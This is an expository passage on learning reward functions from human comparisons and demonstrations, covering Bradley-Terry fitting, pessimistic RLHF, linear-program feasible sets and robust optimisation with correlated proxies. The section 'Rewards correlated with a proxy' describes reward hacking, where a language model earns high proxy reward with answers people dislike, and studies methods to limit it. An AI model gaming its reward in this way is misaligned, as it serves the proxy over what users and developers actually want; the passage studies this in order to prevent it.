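If a person always picks the better answer, each choice shows that the chosen answer's reward is at least as high as the rejected one's. In 2024, Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, wrote this as a linear constraint that also covers whole trajectories:

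total reward of the rejected trajectory − total reward of the chosen one ≤ slack

A positive slack allows the person to pick a slightly worse trajectory, and a negative slack requires the chosen trajectory to be better by a margin. The rewards that satisfy every constraint form a convex set, as they do for demonstrations with a tolerance.

One comparison gives less information about the reward than one optimal demonstration. If there are 1,000 possible answers, demonstrating the best one gives 999 inequalities on the reward, while comparing two answers gives one. But people can often recognise the better of two answers when they couldn't write the best one themselves.

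The alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats choices as random:

probability of choosing the first answer = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of the second − reward of the first))

Under the Boltzmann model with a rationality level of 1, a person comparing two answers has a 73% probability of choosing the one with the higher reward when the rewards differ by 1, and a 95% probability when they differ by 3.

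The two approaches differ when choices are inconsistent, as in the earlier choice between drinks. If people choose the first answer 80 times out of 100, Bradley-Terry gives it a reward about log 4, or 1.39, higher than the second answer's, but hard inequalities allow only equal rewards.

Both approaches leave some ambiguity. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to the same prompt is harmless, as before. The ambiguity is more serious if people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare an answer from one pair with an answer from the other. Without further assumptions, no number of these choices is enough to tell whether A is better than C.

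### Fitting a reward and planning for the worst

To link answers that nobody compared directly, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In a language model, the features could be the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. The method has three steps:

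- Find the weights θ̂ that make the observed choices most likely under the Bradley-Terry model.
- Draw an ellipsoid around θ̂ that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Choose the policy with the highest value under the worst weights in the ellipsoid.

The ellipsoid has the same form as the one for demonstrations:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (θ − θ̂) ≤ f²

The matrix Σ measures how much the compared answers differed in each direction of feature space, so the ellipsoid is narrow in directions where they differed a lot. The small number λ keeps the ellipsoid's width finite in directions where they didn't differ at all. With d features, n comparisons and a suitable λ, f² shrinks in proportion to (d + log(1/δ))/n.

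The constant in f² grows roughly with e²ᴰ, where D is the largest possible difference in reward between two compared answers. By the formula in the proof, raising D from 1 to 10 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 19 million. When one answer is far better, nearly everyone picks it, so the choices hardly show how much better it is.

Write φ(π) for a policy's average features, and v for a reference vector that the designer chooses. The worst case over the ellipsoid then has a simple formula:

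pessimistic value = θ̂ · (φ(π) − v) − f × √((φ(π) − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ(π) − v))

The second term is a penalty for differing from the reference in ways that the comparisons didn't test. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy satisfies

true regret ≤ 2f × √((φ(π*) − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ(π*) − v))

If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value, measured relative to the reference. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, so its true value is at least the pessimistic value of π*, which is below the true value of π* by at most twice the penalty.

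The coverage condition is that the square root stays bounded as data accumulate. The comparisons have to cover the difference between the best policy and the reference, but not every policy. When the condition holds, regret falls as √(d/n). Zhu and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If the comparisons don't cover the best policy, the same bound holds relative to any policy they do cover.

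People sometimes rank several answers at once. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022, learned from rankings split into pairs, so a ranking of four answers counted as six comparisons. Splitting rankings gives a guarantee similar to that of fitting the probability of each whole ranking, but with enough rankings, the second method gives a more precise estimate from the same data.

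### When the fitted reward misleads

Zhu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which planning with θ̂ alone keeps failing. They don't name the two features, but suppose one records whether an answer contains a joke and the other whether it cites a source. The true weights are −1 for a joke and 0.1 for a source.

| Answer | True reward | Comparisons, out of n |
|---|---|---|
| Joke and source | −0.9 | n − 1, all with "joke only" |
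| Joke only | −1 | n |
| Neither | 0 | 1, with "joke only" |
| Source only | 0.1 | 0 |

Only one comparison is between an answer with a joke and an answer without one, and the person has a 27% chance of picking the joke. If they do, the fitted weight on jokes is positive when n is large, and the model tells a joke, which gives a regret of at least 1. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because all the extra comparisons are between two answers with jokes. The average regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

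The pessimistic policy does much better if v is zero, which makes "neither" the reference and its pessimistic value exactly 0. As long as the ellipsoid contains the true weights, both answers with jokes have a negative pessimistic value, so the model never picks them and loses at most 0.1. Once there is enough data to conclude that sources are good, the model switches to "source only". It can do this even though nobody compared that answer with any other, because adding a source to "neither" changes the features in the same way as adding one to "joke only", and people judged that change n − 1 times.

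This success depends on the choice of the reference v. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. Here that is "joke only", which appears in every comparison. Removing the joke then counts as a poorly tested change, because one comparison is too little evidence for a valid 95% ellipsoid to exclude rewards under which people like jokes. The pessimistic policy therefore always tells a joke and loses at least 1, whereas the fitted reward leads to a joke only about 27% of the time.

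Zhu and colleagues also write that subtracting v doesn't change the resulting policy. That is true when planning with a single reward, but subtracting v can change the worst case over a set of rewards, as it does here.

### Value, improvement and regret

Pessimistic learning is a form of maximin. It guards against low value, and subtracting a reference policy's value turns the rule into a guard against doing worse than that policy:

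maximise over policies the minimum over rewards of (value of the policy − value of the reference policy)

The reference policy scores 0, so the best score is at least 0, and the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference under every reward in the set. Syed and Schapire's game gives the same guarantee relative to a demonstrator. Subtracting the reference also cancels unknown constants in the reward, which can distort ordinary maximin.

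Minimax regret subtracts the value of the best policy for each reward instead of the reference policy's value, which can lead to a very different choice. In an earlier example, B was worth 0.1 under one reward and 1 under another, while C was worth 0.11 and 0.2. If the reference policy serves C, switching to B could lose 0.01 or gain 0.8, so the reference-based rule stays with C. It also stays with B if the reference serves B. The minimax-regret policy serves B about 99% of the time, regardless of the reference.

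The regret bound of Zhu and colleagues applies to the true reward and requires the comparisons to cover the best policy under that reward. Other rewards in the ellipsoid may favour answers that the comparisons don't cover. The pessimistic policy can have high regret under those rewards, so it may not be near-optimal under every reward in the ellipsoid.

### A linear program for demonstrations and comparisons

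Comparisons give linear constraints on the reward, so the 2024 linear program can combine them with the constraints from demonstrations. A reward satisfies both sets if it makes the demonstrator nearly optimal and fits every comparison within the slack. The demonstrator's occupancy measure and the transition probabilities are estimated entirely from recorded data, so the constraints are loosened to allow for errors.

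The theorem for demonstrations covers precision, meaning that with high probability the demonstrator is nearly optimal under every reward in the estimated set, compared with policies that visit no state-action pair more than B times as often as the demonstrator does. It doesn't cover recall, so the set may omit the true reward. The error bound also includes a term (1 + B)γᴴ because recordings stop after H steps. With the experiments' settings of B = 100, γ = 0.95 and H = 20, that term alone is about 36, even though regret can't exceed 2 when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

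Kim and colleagues bound how often a reward in the set violates the slack on a new comparison from the same source. With 1,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the bound is about 4%. The bound can hold for a reward fixed in advance, but not for every reward in the set at once. If there are a million answers, some reward fits all 1,000 comparisons and reverses the preference in almost every other pair. Even where the bound holds, it limits errors in predicting choices, not the regret of a policy that seeks out unusual answers.

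They also give an example in which pessimistic learning fails. A person always prefers the third of three answers to the second, and the second to the first. The data contain many comparisons of the first two answers, few of the last two, and none of the first and third. If the first pair is more than about 40 times as common as the second, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the second answer highest. This happens because the total size of the weights is limited, and most of it goes to fitting the common pair. Pessimism doesn't correct this, because the third answer has less data and so gets a larger penalty. A linear program with a negative slack picks the third answer after a single comparison.

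This example favours the linear program because the person never makes a mistake, as the program assumes. The Bradley-Terry model fits badly for the same reason, since it would need infinite differences in reward. In the example with jokes, people choose at random in the way Bradley-Terry assumes, which favours that model. The linear program fails there because the repeated comparisons contradict each other, so no reward achieves a negative slack.

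The experiments used small random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, where the better action earned 1.0 and the worse one 0.9. When simulated people always picked the better trajectory, the linear program's error fell faster than that of pessimistic learning. Replacing some demonstrations with comparisons improved the results, and they improved more when people also reported how much better the chosen trajectory was. Such reports can rule out constant rewards because they require a minimum difference between the two trajectories' rewards.

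### Imperfect demonstrators and a language model

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues applied their intersection of feasible sets to a language model. The model had to solve arithmetic problems with a chain of one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. They created five artificial demonstrators, each of which used one tool correctly and replaced calls to the other tools with dummy calls.

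Researchers added an output to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, that estimates how good each action is relative to the alternatives. They trained one version with the feasible-set method and another with maximum entropy, then tested whether each version scored a fully correct answer above one with at most one wrong tool call. A constant reward would be right half the time.

| Method | Average win rate over 1 to 5 demonstrators |
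|---|---|
| Feasible-set method | 0.702 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.323 |

Maximum entropy did worse than chance because it rewards whatever is common in the data. With all five demonstrators, four of them make the dummy call for any given tool. The feasible-set method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. More than half of its lead over chance was therefore present with one demonstrator, when there were no sets to intersect.

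The experiment shows that the method can learn a useful ranking from poor demonstrations in a language model. The experiment used no human comparisons. Its score measures how the model ranks answers, not how well a language model performs after training on that ranking. As in the grid experiment, the test covers one selected reward rather than the worst one in the set.

### Rewards correlated with a proxy

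A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and a language model can learn to earn a high proxy reward with answers people dislike, which is called reward hacking. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) guard against this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by considering every reward with a given correlation ρ to the proxy. They measure the correlation on a reference policy's behavior, such as that of the language model before it is trained on the proxy.

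First they rescale the rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Let m be the new policy's average proxy reward on this scale. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's occupancies are from the reference policy's. The worst value over the whole set is then

ρ × m − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − m²)

Each reward in the set mixes the proxy with a part unrelated to it. The first term is the policy's reward from the proxy. In the unrelated part, the adversary gives low rewards to whatever the policy does more often than the reference does for reasons the proxy doesn't explain.

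With ρ = 0.4, suppose a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation, so m = 1. If χ² = 1.1, the policy improves on the reference by at least 0.11 standard deviations under every reward in the set. If χ² = 2, it could be worse than the reference by as much as 0.52 standard deviations. The same gain in the proxy is therefore safer when the policy stays closer to the reference. If the policy does something the reference policy never does, the correlation doesn't limit the reward there, so there is no guarantee.

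Liu and colleagues compared their method with ORPO, which also penalises distance from the reference policy but optimises the proxy reward as if it were correct. In the language-model test, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The other four tests were simulations. In the table, the reference policy scores 0 in every column.

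| Test | True reward, ORPO | True reward, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

In the pandemic test, ORPO did worse than the reference under the true reward, and the new method prevented this. In the language-model test, both methods beat the reference, and the extra caution reduced the true reward by about a third.

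All the worst-case values for the new method are negative, while the reference policy's is 0, so keeping the reference policy would have scored higher on the measure the method is meant to maximise. Training produced policies that are more robust than ORPO's, but the formula doesn't guarantee that any of them improves on the reference.

A version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features reached positive worst-case values of 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. These certificates covered only the features in the proxy. The true rewards also used other features, and including them lowered the worst-case values to −0.12 and −0.17.

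The designer also has to choose ρ without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case performance. For the language model, that value was 0.4. They know of no principled way to choose ρ.

Developers can also try to improve the proxy, for example by training several reward models and combining their scores, in the hope that the models disagree on unfamiliar answers. In the language-model test, such an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference, and its worst-case reward was lower than the new method's. Liu and colleagues suggest using better reward models, such as those from InfoRM and RRM (both 2024), as the proxy in their method.

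### Guarantees with neural networks

Zhu and colleagues' ellipsoid remains valid for a language model if only the last layer's weights change, the true reward is a weighted sum of the fixed features, and people choose as Bradley-Terry assumes. In practice, developers usually train the rest of the network too. For such nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data, and they leave open how to remove it. With unlimited data, the true parameters still minimise the fitting loss, but other parameters may fit the comparisons equally well, and training may not find the minimum.

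Developers often penalize a model for moving away from the original language model instead of computing a worst case over a set of rewards. Zhu and colleagues see their theory as a reason for such penalties, because the original model's answers are more likely to resemble those that people compared. The penalty doesn't define a set of rewards, though, so it gives no stated probability of covering the true one.

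The 2026 language-model experiment also replaced the linear program's constraints with penalties. A trained network can violate the constraints slightly, and training penalizes violations only at states and actions in the data. The theorems about intersecting feasible sets assume exact constraints, so they motivate the training method but don't apply to the network it produces.

For correlated proxies, the worst-case formula holds for any kind of policy, but its inputs have to be estimated. A second network estimates how much more often the new policy takes each action than the reference. Liu and colleagues prove that the part of its error due to limited data falls as n^(−1/4), where n is the amount of data, so halving that part takes 16 times as much data. Training this network better, with no other change, raised ORPO's worst case in the glucose test from −27.5 to −8.8, nearly three quarters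 of the way to the new method's result. The formula gives no protection for actions that the reference never takes. The network detected none in the pandemic and glucose tests, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare ones.
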